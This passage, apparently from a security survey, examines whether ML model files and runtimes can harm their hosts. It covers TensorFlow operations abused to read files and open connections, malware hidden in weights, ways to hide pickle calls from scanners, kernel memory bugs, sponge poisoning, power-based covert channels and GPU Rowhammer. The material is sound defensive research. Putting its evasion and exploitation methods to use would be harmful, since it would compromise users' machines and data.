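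Scanners can easily find operations called ReadFile and WriteFile. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *My model is malware to you*, searched for less obvious ones and named the resulting attack TensorAbuse. With the help of language models, they identified 1,083 TensorFlow functions that remain in a saved model and sorted them by what they can do. They built four attacks from 20 of these. Nabeel and Starov (2025), in *Deep Dive into the Abuse of DL APIs*, list similar functions in a later version of TensorFlow. One that creates a dataset from a file can read files unrelated to the model. A printing function can add text to a file, and a debugging function can send data to another computer.

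The four attacks act when the model answers a query, according to *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* (2026). One sends a private file to the attacker, and another reveals the machine's internet address. A third adds the attacker's key to those accepted for login. In the fourth, the model's graph writes a Python file but does not run it. Other programs later load that file in place of a common library, which lets the attacker run arbitrary code.

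In tests by Zhu and colleagues, Hugging Face, TensorFlow Hub and a scanner called ModelScan missed all four attacks. Monitoring the model while it runs works better. *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis* reports a monitor that caught all four. ModelShield, which Ali and Case (2026) describe in *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*, also caught all four. It runs each model, records the system calls and identifies those the model caused. Both monitors were tested on attacks that were already public, so the results do not show how they would handle new ones.

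TensorAbuse shows that TensorFlow graphs can do more than arithmetic, but attackers do not seem to exploit this much. In 2025, Kellas and colleagues knew of no real attack that used SavedModel or ONNX operations. ONNX is harder to abuse because its standard operations have no side effects.

| Format | Can loading run the maker's code? | Can a query do more than arithmetic? | What the user needs from elsewhere |
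|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted pickle | Yes | Yes, because the loaded object can include code | Sometimes the library that defines its classes |
| PyTorch, weights only | Only functions on a short list | Depends on the architecture code | Architecture code |
| Safetensors | No | Depends on the architecture code | Architecture code |
| Keras with safe mode | Not by design, but flaws have allowed it | Depends on the layers | Code for any custom layers |
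| TensorFlow SavedModel | Users should assume so | Yes, including file and network access | Nothing |
| ONNX, standard operations | No | No | Nothing |

The table describes what each format permits when its loader works correctly. A bug in the loader or in a kernel could let a file do more than the table lists.

### Malware stored in the weights

Weights have room for data unrelated to the model's task. The common 32-bit format uses one bit for a weight's sign, eight for its scale and 23 for its digits. Changing the last 8 bits alters a weight by at most about 0.003%, and changing the last 16 by less than 0.8%. A network with 25 million weights fills 100 MB, so 25 MB of other data could be hidden in the last 8 bits of its weights, or 50 MB in the last 16.

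Nabeel and Starov cite two earlier projects, EvilModel and MaleficNet, which hid malware in a network's weights with little effect on its performance. Smaller number formats leave less space for hidden data. Converting 32-bit weights to bfloat16, a 16-bit format, removes the last 16 bits of each weight and any data hidden in them.

Malware hidden in a model's weights is inert because the runtime uses it only as slightly inaccurate numbers, never as instructions. To become a threat, it needs an extractor, a program that collects the right bits, puts them in order and has the operating system run the result. The extractor might arrive in a pickle file or in the repository's Python code, or might already be on the machine. In each case the attacker can run code without the weights, which only carry a larger payload past a virus scanner.

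A TensorFlow graph that can write files could do part of the extractor's work. If the graph is limited to arithmetic, hidden malware does not violate the confinement claim, because the claim makes an exception for the memory that stores the numbers.

### How well scanners find malicious files

Model-sharing sites rely mostly on scanners, which examine a file without loading it. A typical scanner for pickle files lists the functions that a file imports and checks them against a list of dangerous ones. This can flag harmless files, because some functions that are useful to attackers also have legitimate uses. For example, many harmless image models need Python's getattr, which fetches a named part of an object. Qin and colleagues inspected all 21 files in their sample that Hugging Face had labelled "unsafe" and found that every one was harmless.

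Attackers can also hide a function call from a scanner. Pickle lets a number stand for a function and looks up the number in a table. Qin and colleagues made two files that change the table and then use the number, so the dangerous function's name never appears in the import. ModelScan did not flag either file. PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses, flagged both because it did not recognise the import, but it did not work out what the files would do.

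Ali and Case compared several tools on the 336 models that Kellas and colleagues had collected:

| Tool | Method | Malicious models missed (of 84) | Harmless models flagged or blocked (of 252) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PickleBall | Allows only the functions a library needs | 0 | 51 |
| PickleScan | Compares imports with lists | 5 | 16 |
| ModelScan | Compares operations with a list | 9 | 16 |
| ModelShield | Runs the model and watches system calls | 37 | 0 |

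In 23 of ModelShield's 37 misses, the supposedly malicious code ran but did only something harmless, such as printing a message. In others, the code failed because the test machine lacked a package or ran Linux instead of Windows. The misses still point to a weakness of the method, which cannot detect code that waits for a particular date, input or machine.

Two newer scanners examine more than function names. SafePickle, by Ohayon and colleagues, counts how often each pickle instruction occurs and passes the counts to a trained classifier. It detected all nine files in a set that other researchers had designed to evade scanners. DITTO, by Qin and colleagues, imitates pickle's virtual machine without performing the dangerous steps, then asks a language model whether the recorded steps make sense for loading a model. It caught all 92 malicious files in its test and wrongly flagged 0.7% of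 959 harmless ones. Qin and colleagues built that test themselves, and it includes the table attack they had discovered.

### How many uploads are malicious

Counts of scanner warnings greatly overstate the number of attacks. Digregorio and colleagues cite a Hugging Face report that one company's scanner had found 352,000 unsafe or suspicious issues in 51,700 models by April 2025. Ohayon and colleagues estimate that about 98% of the pickle files that scanners mark as unsafe on Hugging Face are false alarms.

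Ali and Case's estimate is better because they ran the models and confirmed the results. Among 105,000 models uploaded to Hugging Face between 25 March and 5 May 2026, they found 41 malicious ones, or about one in 2,600. They found none among 40,000 models on two other sites. In a further scan of 224,164 Hugging Face models, which ended on 19 August, they found 105 more. They describe only four of the 146 as real-world malware.

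The true number of malicious models is probably higher. In a sample of 10,000 models, Ali and Case also ran the static scanners and checked every warning by hand. They found eight malicious models, five of which ModelShield had detected.

All 41 models found in the first scan used pickle or a format that can contain it. None was a TensorFlow graph, but TensorFlow and Keras models made up only 0.8% of those scanned. The code ran during loading in 22 cases and when a program used the loaded object in the other 19, so checking only the loading step would have missed almost half.

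One of the four real attacks opened a connection that gave a remote attacker control of the machine. It was downloaded 108 times in three days, and none of the site's scanners detected it. The repository was presented as holding a language model whose weights take up about 300 MB, but its model file was 10.2 kB.

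## Can particular numbers trigger a bug in the software that runs the model?

Even when a model file holds only weights and a trusted library supplies the graph, the runtime's kernels still process the weights. The confinement claim assumes that these kernels are correct for every value. A faulty kernel may return a wrong number, which affects only the model's results. It may also read or write memory outside its own arrays (a memory error), which can affect the rest of the process.

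### How a kernel leaves its array

A kernel finds a number in an array by its distance from the start. In an array of 100 four-byte numbers, the positions run from 0 to 99. Python reports an error if a program tries to read position 100 of a 100-item list, but ordinary code in C++ or CUDA, NVIDIA's extension of C++ for its GPUs, doesn't check whether the position is valid. If it's 100, the program uses whatever four bytes follow the array. Reading them can reveal unrelated data, and writing to them can change data that another part of the program relies on. If the process isn't allowed to use that address, the operating system stops it, a crash known as a segmentation fault.

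Developers accept this risk because C++ is fast. *IvySyn* (Christou, Jin and colleagues, 2022) counts more than 280 entries for TensorFlow memory-safety flaws in 2021 and 2022 in the CVE list, a public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. According to *GPU-Fuzz* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a GPU's main memory holds the kernels' instructions as well as their data, and the GPU does not block writes to the instructions. A stray write could therefore change the code that the GPU runs next.

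An attacker might reach a memory error by choosing any of four things:

- an input file, such as a photograph, that a decoder must read
- the settings of an operation or the shapes of its arrays
- a model file that the loader must parse
- the values of the weights or activations (the intermediate results) in an otherwise normal model

### Malformed images and model files

Decoders run before the forward pass and have to interpret a file that a stranger may have written. *Security Risks in Deep Learning Implementations* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2017) reports 15 vulnerabilities in software used by the frameworks TensorFlow, Torch and Caffe. Eleven were in OpenCV, an image-processing library, and the rest were in other supporting libraries.

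One OpenCV flaw involved BMP images, which can include a list of colours and the list's length. OpenCV reserved 1,024 bytes, enough for 256 colours, but used the length in the file to decide how many to copy. A length above 256 made it overwrite the memory after the reserved space. Xiao and colleagues used such a file to take remote control of a machine running a sample Caffe image classifier. Most of the other flaws only crashed or stalled a program. For example, a sound file could send a function in the numerical library NumPy into an endless loop.

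Decoders are still a risk. In February 2026 the US National Vulnerability Database listed a flaw in vLLM, a program that serves language models and also accepts images. If a user sent an invalid image, the error message revealed a memory address. Operating systems place a program's memory at random addresses to make attacks harder, and this leak cut the possibilities from 4 billion to about 8. An attacker could combine the leak with an overflow in a JPEG2000 image decoder to run code on the server.

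TensorFlow's developers consider it safe to accept PNG, BMP, GIF, WAV and a few other formats from untrusted sources, based on the security history of the libraries that read them. They recommend a sandbox for all other formats, including JPEG. A classifier that takes pixels directly from a built-in camera avoids most of this risk, although Xiao and colleagues point out that an attacker could imitate a camera that sends its data to a remote server.

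A model file loader can have the same kind of bug. The file includes the size of each array, and a parser that uses a false size without checking it may read or write past the memory it has reserved. Such a bug would let a file do harm even if its format, unlike pickle, has no instruction for calling a function. Xiao and colleagues list malformed models as a possible attack route, but none of the 15 vulnerabilities they report was in a model parser.

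### Unusual settings and shapes

A convolution's settings include its filter size and its stride, which is how far the filter moves at each step. These settings and the array shapes determine the kernel's loop limits and the addresses it uses. If the code miscalculates a size, the kernel can access memory outside its array, regardless of the numbers in the array.

Li and colleagues looked for such mistakes by fuzzing, which means running a program on many generated inputs and watching for failures. Random settings would often be invalid, so they first extracted 45 rules for valid settings from the documentation of 13 operators. One rule gives the height of a convolution's output:

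H_out = (H_in + 2P − D(K − 1) − 1) / S + 1

Here H_in is the input's height, P is the padding at each edge, K is the filter's height, D is the spacing between the filter's elements and S is the stride. With H_in = 128, P = 1, D = 1, K = 5 and S = 1, the output height is 126.

GPU-Fuzz passes these rules to a solver, a program that finds numbers satisfying all of them. It then excludes one of the values just used and runs the solver again, which gradually forces the search into unusual combinations. It runs each combination in the frameworks PyTorch, TensorFlow and PaddlePaddle while an NVIDIA tool checks for invalid memory accesses.

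The search found 13 previously unknown bugs: seven in PyTorch, two in TensorFlow and four in PaddlePaddle. Seven of the 13 were memory errors. In five of these, all in PyTorch, the program carried on without reporting a problem. The six bugs that were not memory errors all stopped the program with an error message.

One PyTorch bug appeared in a transposed convolution, an operation that enlarges an array, when the stride was 200 in both directions. PyTorch counted the elements with a 64-bit number, then copied the count into a 32-bit variable, which keeps only the lower half of the bits. A count of 5,000,000,000 would become 705,032,704. PyTorch used the wrong count to divide the work among GPU threads, and some threads wrote outside the output array.

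GPU-Fuzz searched settings and shapes, not trained weights. Its published test programs fill the arrays with random numbers, because the bugs it looks for don't depend on those numbers. A stranger can set a stride of 200 by supplying the graph or the configuration file, but not by supplying only weights. Someone who sends pictures may be able to choose their size, unless the site resizes them to a fixed shape. Some graphs also compute a shape from values, through operations such as Reshape, and could then pass a harmful size to a faulty kernel.

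Li and colleagues also ran NNSmith, an older fuzzer that varies the structure of whole networks. In four-hour runs on PyTorch, NNSmith found an average of 293 numerical inconsistencies and no memory errors, while GPU-Fuzz found an average of 26 memory errors. The inconsistencies also show that kernels are not always correct, but they change only the results.

### What happens with extreme values

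IvySyn, the fuzzer that Christou and colleagues built, tested the contents of arrays as well as their shapes. It called 1,159 TensorFlow and PyTorch kernels directly and crashed 184 of them. For 135 of the crashes it also produced a short Python program that caused the same failure:

| What IvySyn changed | Segmentation faults | Failed internal checks | Arithmetic errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
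| Array sizes | 29 | 10 | 7 | 46 |
| Array contents, to extreme values | 2 | 22 | 1 | 25 |
| Other arguments or properties | 28 | 24 | 12 | 64 |

Extreme values caused fewer crashes than unusual sizes, and the crashes were mostly less dangerous. In 22 of the 25 cases, one of TensorFlow's own checks failed and stopped the process, which prevents memory corruption but could still let an attacker shut down a service. Segmentation faults can be more serious. Christou and colleagues analysed 55 of the 59 and found that 28 came from following a null pointer, which usually only crashes the program. The other 27 were reads or writes that an attacker might exploit to read or change memory. TensorFlow's and PyTorch's developers fixed 61 vulnerabilities as a result of the study.

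In one case, IvySyn passed a huge negative number to a TensorFlow operation that measures how different two sequences are. The operation used the number as a position in a sequence and wrote to an invalid address. A convolution doesn't use its weights as positions, so a huge weight only produces a huge product.

IvySyn filled each array with a single repeated value, so it would miss a bug that needed a particular combination of numbers. Fuzzers that look for untested parts of a program also have difficulty with neural networks. Xiao and colleagues found that almost all images take the same path through a digit classifier, so the fuzzer gets little guidance about which image to try next.

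### A score that becomes an index

Values are the narrowest of the four routes because three conditions must hold before weights or activations alone can cause a memory error. The graph must turn a value into a position, a size or a choice of branch, the code must lack a correct check, and the attacker must be able to produce the harmful value.

Suppose a graph converts a classifier's probability into one of ten confidence grades. It multiplies the probability by 10, drops the fraction and reads that row of a table with rows numbered 0 to 9. A probability of 0.73 selects row 7. Each row contains four 4-byte numbers, so the table fills 160 bytes and row 7 starts 112 bytes from the beginning.

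A probability of exactly 1 selects row 10, which does not exist. Softmax can return exactly 1 with ordinary weights and an easy picture, because the computer rounds the result when one score is far above the others. If the kernel checks the row number, it reports an error instead of reading. Without the check, it reads the 16 bytes after the table and passes them to the next operation as if they were a grade.

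A similar mistake occurred in vLLM. In speculative decoding, a small model proposes several tokens (words or word fragments) and a larger model accepts or rejects them. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-54234*, published in July 2026, certain combinations of valid requests made the software choose a replacement token whose number was one past the end of the vocabulary. A later step changed the number to −1 and used it in an embedding lookup. A check on the GPU detected the invalid number and crashed the process, which also ended other users' requests.

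Values can also trigger a bug without making a kernel read or write outside its arrays. VeOmni's *Fused MoE Kernel Notes* describes such a bug in a library for training mixture-of-experts models. The kernel worked correctly only if no expert received more rows than there were tokens. With 128 tokens and two choices of expert for each, a single expert could receive 256 rows if both choices were always the same. The kernel could then leave rows unwritten, and the next step would use old numbers still in memory. The bug can go unnoticed because ordinary routing usually sends each token to two different experts.

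### NaN and infinity

The 32-bit number format has special codes for infinity and NaN ("not a number"). A result above about 3.4 × 10³⁸ becomes infinity, and a calculation with no defined answer, such as infinity minus infinity, gives NaN. Very large weights can produce both. Any sum or product that includes NaN is also NaN, so a single NaN in an early layer can spread to every score. In dense and convolutional layers, this ruins the answer but does not change which memory addresses the software uses.

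Checks on values are more vulnerable, because every less-than or greater-than comparison with NaN is false. Suppose a programmer protects the grade table by rejecting any probability that is below 0 or at least 1. NaN passes this check, and the program then converts it to a whole number to use as the row number. C++ does not define the result of that conversion, so the row number could be far outside the table. A check that accepts only probabilities of at least 0 and below 1 would reject NaN.

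vLLM contained an error of this kind until 2026. Each request can set a temperature, which controls how random the model's choice of words is. OSV's *CVE-2026-54235* (2026), an entry in a database of flaws in open-source software, explains that NaN and infinity both passed the server's checks on this number. They then reached GPU kernels and could crash the process. The temperature is a setting in the request, not a weight or an activation.

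### Servers that array contents could corrupt

In another vLLM flaw, the contents of an array were enough to cause a write outside it. vLLM lets users send embeddings, the rows of numbers normally looked up for each word, in place of text. A user could send them as a sparse array, which lists only the nonzero values and their positions. To expand it, PyTorch reserves space for the full array and copies each value to its position. If the full array has 1,000 places and the list gives position 5,000, PyTorch writes the value outside the array unless the software checks the position first.

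PyTorch 2.8.0 turned off this check by default, and vLLM did not add its own. NVD's *CVE-2025-62164*, published in November 2025, warns that a crafted array could crash the server and might let an attacker run code on it. PyTorch's restricted loader does not prevent this kind of attack, because the array does not need to name a function.

vLLM's developers first responded by turning the feature off by default. The underlying mistake remained, and it received a second entry, NVD's *CVE-2026-56340* (2026), which covers negative positions as well as positions that are too large. NVD's severity score for this entry counts only the loss of service, although the description also mentions possible memory corruption.

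These flaws show that kernels are not correct for every value, at least in the operation that expands sparse arrays. But the harmful numbers were positions in a special format that a user sent to the server. An ordinary image classifier that receives a full array of pixels never performs this operation. Sparse weights from a stranger could also contain bad positions, which would matter if the loader expanded them without a check.

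Most reported flaws in AI software have causes other than particular input numbers. *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* (2026) examined 295 security advisories and found that code injection was the most frequent weakness, with 24 cases, followed by command injection and unsafe loading of saved objects, with 22 each. NVIDIA's Triton server has had memory errors, but Zero Day Initiative's *NVIDIA Triton Inference Server IPC Push Out-Of-Bounds Write Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025) traces one of the most serious to malformed messages between processes. AhnLab's *NVIDIA Product Security Update Advisory* lists a different Triton flaw that could interrupt the service when certain input values were combined with certain model configurations. In *Continuous Discovery of Vulnerabilities in LLM Serving Systems with Fuzzing*, Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found 15 potential vulnerabilities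 in two similar servers, vLLM and SGLang, by varying the timing and combination of valid requests.

### Which memory bugs TensorFlow counts

TensorFlow's developers count memory corruption as a vulnerability only if an attacker can exploit it through a "production-grade, benign" model, so they ask anyone who reports such a bug to demonstrate it on a model that Alphabet, Google's parent company, has published.

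An attacker who supplies a malicious TensorFlow graph can already use it to write files, so a memory error in a convolution would give them little extra power. An attacker who can only send pictures to a trusted model would gain much more from the same error, and the rule covers that case.

It does not cover a user who loads a stranger's weights into a trusted graph that performs only arithmetic. In that case the stranger has no other way to run code, so a bug that particular weights could trigger would be useful to the stranger. But the policy discourages using untrusted checkpoints (files of saved weights) and does not count the resulting problems as vulnerabilities, so the official number of TensorFlow vulnerabilities can be lower than the number of memory errors in its kernels.

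None of these studies or vulnerability records describes ordinary training producing weights that exploit a memory error. This fits the argument that the loss does not reward such weights. Training could still trigger a bug by accident. An unstable run can fill a network with NaN values, and a kernel that handles them badly could then fail.

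## Can a running model affect the hardware through power, time or memory errors?

Every forward pass uses electricity, gives off heat, takes time and occupies memory. ResNet-18, a small image classifier, performs about 2 billion operations on one 224 × 224 picture, and the larger VGG-16 performs about 20 billion (Cinà, Demontis and colleagues, *Energy-Latency Attacks via Sponge Poisoning*, 2022). An operator can plan for this resource use, and it is consistent with the confinement claim as long as it doesn't depend on the particular numbers in the weights and input.

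On real processors, a classifier's power use can vary greatly with the values it computes, and its running time sometimes varies too. Its memory use stays the same when array shapes are fixed. The differences in power and time could matter to the host if they slowed other programs, carried information to them or corrupted their stored data.

### Why some numbers need more power

A processor represents a number as a row of bits, each a high or low voltage on a wire. Changing a bit means charging or discharging the wire and switching the transistors connected to it, which takes energy. Leaving a bit unchanged takes very little. If a multiplier receives 0101 twice in a row, none of its input bits change between the two steps. If it receives 0101 and then 1010, all four change and many transistors inside the multiplier switch as well, so it uses more energy for the same number of multiplications.

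Bhalachandra, Austin and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the Impact of Input Entropy on FPU, CPU, and GPU Power*, measured how input values affect the power drawn by an NVIDIA A100, a data-centre GPU. They multiplied two 16,384 × 16,384 matrices 100 times, in one run with all the elements of a matrix set to the same value and in another with each element set to a random number between 0 and 1. The GPU drew about 239 watts with the constant matrices and 398 watts with the random ones, or 67% more. It also performed about 4% fewer operations per second with the random matrices, so each multiplication used about 188 joules, compared with 108 for the constant ones.

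The arrangement of the values affected power more than their size did. The GPU drew as much power multiplying matrices that were half zeros and half random numbers as it did with fully random ones if the zeros and random numbers were finely mixed, because the multipliers' inputs then kept changing. It came close to its 400-watt rating even with a matrix containing only zeros and one repeated number when the two values formed a fine checkerboard. The effect was smaller on a 64-core AMD processor, where random values raised power by 19%, from 158 to 188 watts, and hardly changed the running time.

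These extremes probably overstate the difference between two ordinary classifiers. Trained weights vary from one position to the next much as random numbers do, so most models should be near the top of the range. Inputs can also make a difference. If a picture makes a ReLU layer output mostly zeros, the next layer receives long runs of identical numbers.

Bhalachandra and colleagues were more concerned about many processors changing their power use at once. A large scientific job might start with arrays of zeros that gradually fill with effectively random numbers. If all its processes ran in one rack of computers, the rack's power use could rise sharply.

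### How a power limit turns energy into time

A GPU has a maximum power. When a kernel would exceed it, the GPU's firmware lowers the voltage and the clock speed, which sets how many steps the processor takes per second. Liu, Mo and colleagues (2026), in *Joule is FLOP*, give a simple approximation for a kernel running close to this limit:

t ≈ E / P_cap

Here t is the running time in seconds, E is the energy the kernel needs in joules, and P_cap is the power limit in watts. NVIDIA's B200 has a limit of about 1,000 watts, so a kernel that needs 2 joules takes about 2 milliseconds. If processing different numbers raised the energy to 2.2 joules, the same instructions would take about 2.2 milliseconds.

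Liu and colleagues tested how energy use affects speed by comparing two kernels for the same matrix multiplication. Their kernel needed 0.6% more clock cycles than the best one in NVIDIA's library, but it used 5.6% less energy and ran 5.19% faster. It saved energy by moving less data, but multiplying numbers that need less energy should have the same effect on speed.

The approximation fits the A100 results, since the random matrices drew almost exactly the rated power and ran slightly slower. It also fits a study by Gregersen and colleagues (2024), summarised in *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (Tao, Bhagia and colleagues, 2026). Gregersen and colleagues varied the values, bit patterns and number of zeros in matrices on an A100, and repeated some experiments on three other GPU models. Power changed by up to nearly 40%, but in the main A100 experiments the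 average running time stayed the same to within microseconds. Gregersen and colleagues had chosen a matrix size that mostly kept the GPU below its limit.

Tao and colleagues found a larger effect on running time by accident. They develop Olmo-core, software for training language models, and were comparing two ways of sending data between GPUs. One of them seemed to speed up the matrix multiplications that followed. The advantage disappeared once both versions used the same kind of weights, because one had been multiplying by whatever happened to be in unused memory. The researchers then timed two kinds of multiplication on an NVIDIA B300, changing only the values of the weights:

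| Weights | Grouped multiplication | Single large multiplication |
|---|---|---|
| Random, normally distributed | 31.06 ms | 24.72 ms |
| Random signs, all the same size | 25.98 ms | 24.16 ms |
| One repeated value | 20.61 ms | 24.35 ms |
| All zeros | 18.90 ms | 19.42 ms |

A grouped multiplication handles several matrices in one kernel, as mixture-of-experts layers require. All-zero weights cut the time of the grouped multiplication by 39% and that of the single multiplication by 21%. A repeated value greatly affected one of the two but barely affected the other.

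Tao and colleagues ran the test once, with five timed repetitions, and did not record power or clock speed, so the cause is uncertain. They do not conclude that the GPU skipped multiplications by zero, because NVIDIA's public interfaces describe no such shortcut. In a separate test, very large matrix multiplications held B300 GPUs at their power limit. The clock fell from 1,174 to 960 MHz, and the GPUs performed 15% fewer operations per second. That test varied the shapes of the matrices, not their values, but it shows that a power limit can slow this hardware.

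Two models with the same graph and array shapes can draw different amounts of power, and on some hardware they take different times, so the strict form of the premise about physical effects is false. Another program waiting for the same GPU could detect the difference. But the power limit also protects the hardware, because the firmware slows down a calculation that draws too much power before it can overload the chip.

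### Inputs and weights that raise the cost

An attacker can search for inputs that raise a model's energy use or response time, usually without changing its answer. Shumailov and colleagues introduced these inputs, called sponge examples. Their attacks on language-processing models raised both energy use and response time by a factor of about 30, according to *Driving up Inference Energy on SNNs* (Raptis and Stratigopoulos, 2026). They also tested Microsoft Azure's translation service without access to its model, and its response time rose by a factor of 6,000, according to *Energy-Latency Attacks*, a survey of the field (Brachemi Meftah, Hamidouche and colleagues, 2025).

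Factors this large are possible because the amount of work a language system does can depend on the text. A longer sequence of tokens takes more work to read, and a translation model runs again for each token it writes. The work done by an image classifier with fixed array shapes does not vary in this way.

Raptis and Stratigopoulos describe how Phantom Sponges, an attack on object detectors, first tried and failed to increase the computation in the network's own layers. It succeeded by altering pictures so that the detector proposed many overlapping boxes, which lengthened the step that removes duplicates. Attacks on early-exit networks similarly keep the network's confidence low, so that all its layers run.

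An attacker can also increase the work done by hardware that skips zeros. Cinà and colleagues cite a finding that, on average, 44% of the operations in neural networks are additions or multiplications with zero. Some specialised chips skip these operations because they don't affect the answer. One such design processed 37% more pictures per second and used half the energy. If a chip skipped every such operation, an average network would need only 56% of the full number. Values that removed all the zeros would then increase the work by a factor of about 1.8 (1 / 0.56). The attack can undo the chip's savings, but it cannot add multiplications that the graph doesn't contain.

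Sponge poisoning builds this extra cost into the weights, so that ordinary inputs become expensive. Cinà and colleagues consider a customer who pays another company to train a model and checks only that the result is accurate enough. The dishonest company trains the model to minimise

Σ L(x, y, w) − λ Σ E(x, w)

L is the usual loss for an input x with correct answer y and weights w, summed over all the training examples. E measures the network's activity, summed over the examples the attacker uses to increase it. λ sets how strongly training favours high activity over accuracy.

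For E, Cinà and colleagues use a smooth approximation of the number of nonzero activations, because the exact count changes in jumps and gives backpropagation no useful gradient. The approximation adds φ² / (φ² + σ) for each activation φ, where σ is a small constant. With σ = 0.0001, an activation of 0 counts as 0, and an activation of 0.1 counts as 0.99. Training can therefore fill a layer with small nonzero numbers that increase the work but have little effect on the answer. In their experiments, the poisoned models stayed accurate but lost almost all the benefit of the zero-skipping hardware.

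This extra term makes training favour physical effects, which an ordinary loss does not do. Reversing the term's sign makes a model use less energy, and Cinà and colleagues used this to repair poisoned models.

Ordinary GPU kernels don't skip zeros, so a poisoned model doesn't make them perform more operations. Power use may still be somewhat higher because more bits switch.

Neurons in a spiking neural network send occasional pulses instead of a full array of numbers. On chips designed for these networks, a neuron that sends no pulse uses almost no energy, so energy use depends on the input. Raptis and Stratigopoulos computed a separate change to each input, which raised the number of operations by a factor of 1.5 to 2.6 while the network gave the same answer at least 98% of the time. A single change applied to every input raised the number by a factor of 1.09 to 1.24. They estimated energy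 use from a published figure for energy per operation on Intel's Loihi chip rather than measuring it.

Sponge attacks can drain a battery, raise an electricity bill or make other users wait, but they don't give the attacker access to anything on the host.

### What a covert channel would need

A model could leak data through power or time only if its power draw or running time varied with that data and a receiver outside the model measured the variation. Someone would almost certainly have built such a model for that purpose.

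The survey by Brachemi Meftah and colleagues lists a 2025 attack that could let an image classifier leak information about its input through its energy use or running time. The poisoned classifier produces fewer zero activations only when the input contains a trigger. On a chip that skips zeros, the energy or time used by a forward pass would then reveal one bit, whether the trigger was present. To leak more, the model would have to encode other features of the image in its number of nonzero activations and still return the right labels. An attacker could train for this by adding a term to the loss, much as in sponge poisoning.

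The receiver could be a program that reads the GPU's power. Bhalachandra and colleagues took a reading every 100 milliseconds with NVIDIA's management tool. If each reading carried one bit, the channel would send 10 bits per second, enough to reveal in one second which of 1,000 labels the classifier gave a picture. Sending the pixel values of a 224 × 224 colour picture, about 1.2 million bits, would take more than 33 hours. A program running on the same GPU at the same time could instead time its own work, because a power limit slows the clock for both programs.

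These rates assume that the receiver can tell high activity from low in every reading. A forward pass may last only a few milliseconds, much less than the interval between readings, and other programs affect the same measurement, so the sender would probably have to repeat each bit many times. The experiments on the A100 and B300 also used extreme matrices, such as those whose entries are all equal, which a working classifier could not use throughout. They show that the physical effect exists, but they don't measure how much data a real model could send with it.

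This channel would be useful to a model's maker who can run a program on the same machine but can't access other users' pictures or results, which is close to the situation Lampson described. Someone who already sees the model's outputs would rarely need the channel.

### How repeated memory access flips bits

Differences in power use and running time do not change the contents of memory. Rowhammer, a weakness in memory chips, lets a program change data that it has no permission to write.

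Main memory stores each bit as electric charge in a tiny capacitor. The charge leaks away, so the memory regularly refreshes every row of cells by restoring its charge. To read any part of a row, the memory must open the whole row. Opening one row many times in quick succession makes the neighbouring rows lose charge faster, and a bit flips if its cell loses too much before the next refresh. In *GDDRHammer*, Hu, Brown and colleagues cite the smallest number of openings known to flip a bit: about 139,000 in DDR3, 10,000 in the newer DDR4 and 4,800 in LPDDR4, a low-power type.

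Manufacturers have responded with circuits that monitor for heavily used memory rows and refresh their neighbours early. These circuits can track only a limited number of rows, and attackers have found access patterns that bypass them.

Refresh Management, a newer defence against bit flips, counts how often programs open rows in each bank, a separately operated section of a memory chip. It blocks a bank that reaches a limit until a refresh has taken place. *Not so Refreshing* demonstrates side-channel attacks on GPU memory that use this feature, through which one program can observe another's memory use. It also reports that an older method, which times accesses to recently opened rows, did not work on the GPUs studied.

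A bit flip is most useful to an attacker in a page table, which maps a program's memory addresses to physical locations. GPUs keep their page tables in their own memory. If a flip changes an entry so that it points to another page table, the attacker's program can rewrite its own address mappings and then read or change anything in GPU memory.

Two other protections may still prevent this. The input–output memory management unit (IOMMU) limits which parts of the host's memory a device such as a GPU can access. Error-correcting code (ECC) memory stores extra bits with each block of data, so it can correct any single flipped bit in the block and detect any two.

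### Five attacks on graphics memory

Researchers had studied Rowhammer on ordinary processors for about a decade before Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025), in *GPUHammer*, demonstrated it on a separate graphics card. They flipped eight bits on an NVIDIA RTX A6000. Four stronger attacks followed in 2026:

| Attack | Cards | Main result | Did the IOMMU have to be off? | Did ECC have to be off? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
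| GPUHammer | RTX A6000 | Damaged a model's accuracy | The attack stayed in GPU memory | Yes |
| GDDRHammer | RTX A6000, in a study of 25 cards | Read and wrote all of the host's memory | Yes | Yes |
| GeForge | RTX 3060 and A6000 | Full control of the host | Yes | Yes |
| GPUBreach | RTX A6000 | Full control of the host | No | Yes |
| GPUThor | RTX A4000, A4500, A5000 and A6000 | Crashes and escalation of privileges despite ECC | No | No |

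*GDDRHammer*, by Hu and colleagues, showed that the vulnerable A6000 in the 2025 study was not unusual. Nearly all the A6000s they tested were vulnerable, with an average of 129 bit flips per memory bank. *GeForge*, by Wan, Guo and colleagues, showed that the RTX 3060, a common desktop card, is vulnerable too. Their attack caused 1,171 bit flips on the RTX 3060 and 202 on the A6000, according to Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026). Both attacks changed page tables so that the GPU could reach the host's memory. An active IOMMU would have prevented that step, but many computers leave it off by default.

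In *GPUBreach*, Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026) bypassed the IOMMU. The IOMMU has to let the GPU write to some memory that it shares with its driver, the operating system's software for controlling the GPU. The driver relied on the contents of this memory being correct. By corrupting them, the researchers made the driver write outside its own arrays and gained full control of the operating system. They also read secret cryptographic keys belonging to another program on the same GPU.

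ECC still stopped all four of these attacks, and NVIDIA recommended turning it on, as did HotHardware's *NVIDIA GPU Security Flaw* in April 2026. On cards like the A6000, ECC uses about 6% of the memory and can slow programs by up to 10%, so some cloud services leave it off.

*GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) showed that ECC is not enough either. Its method produced about 114,000 flips per gigabyte on an A6000, compared with 16 for GPUHammer, and about 378,000 on an A5000. With so many flips, some fall in the same protected block. With ECC off, the researchers found 387 cases of two flips in one block, which ECC would have detected but not repaired, and two cases of three. ECC can mistake three flips for one and "repair" the wrong bit, leaving corrupted data that the GPU treats as correct.

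With ECC turned on, the researchers' A6000 had about one unrepairable error per hour, and each error stopped the GPU until someone reset it. On a cloud service, recovery can take up to 20 minutes. The GPU kept running for about 10 milliseconds after detecting a double-bit error, and during that time their program could use the corrupted data. This was one way they escalated their privileges despite ECC.

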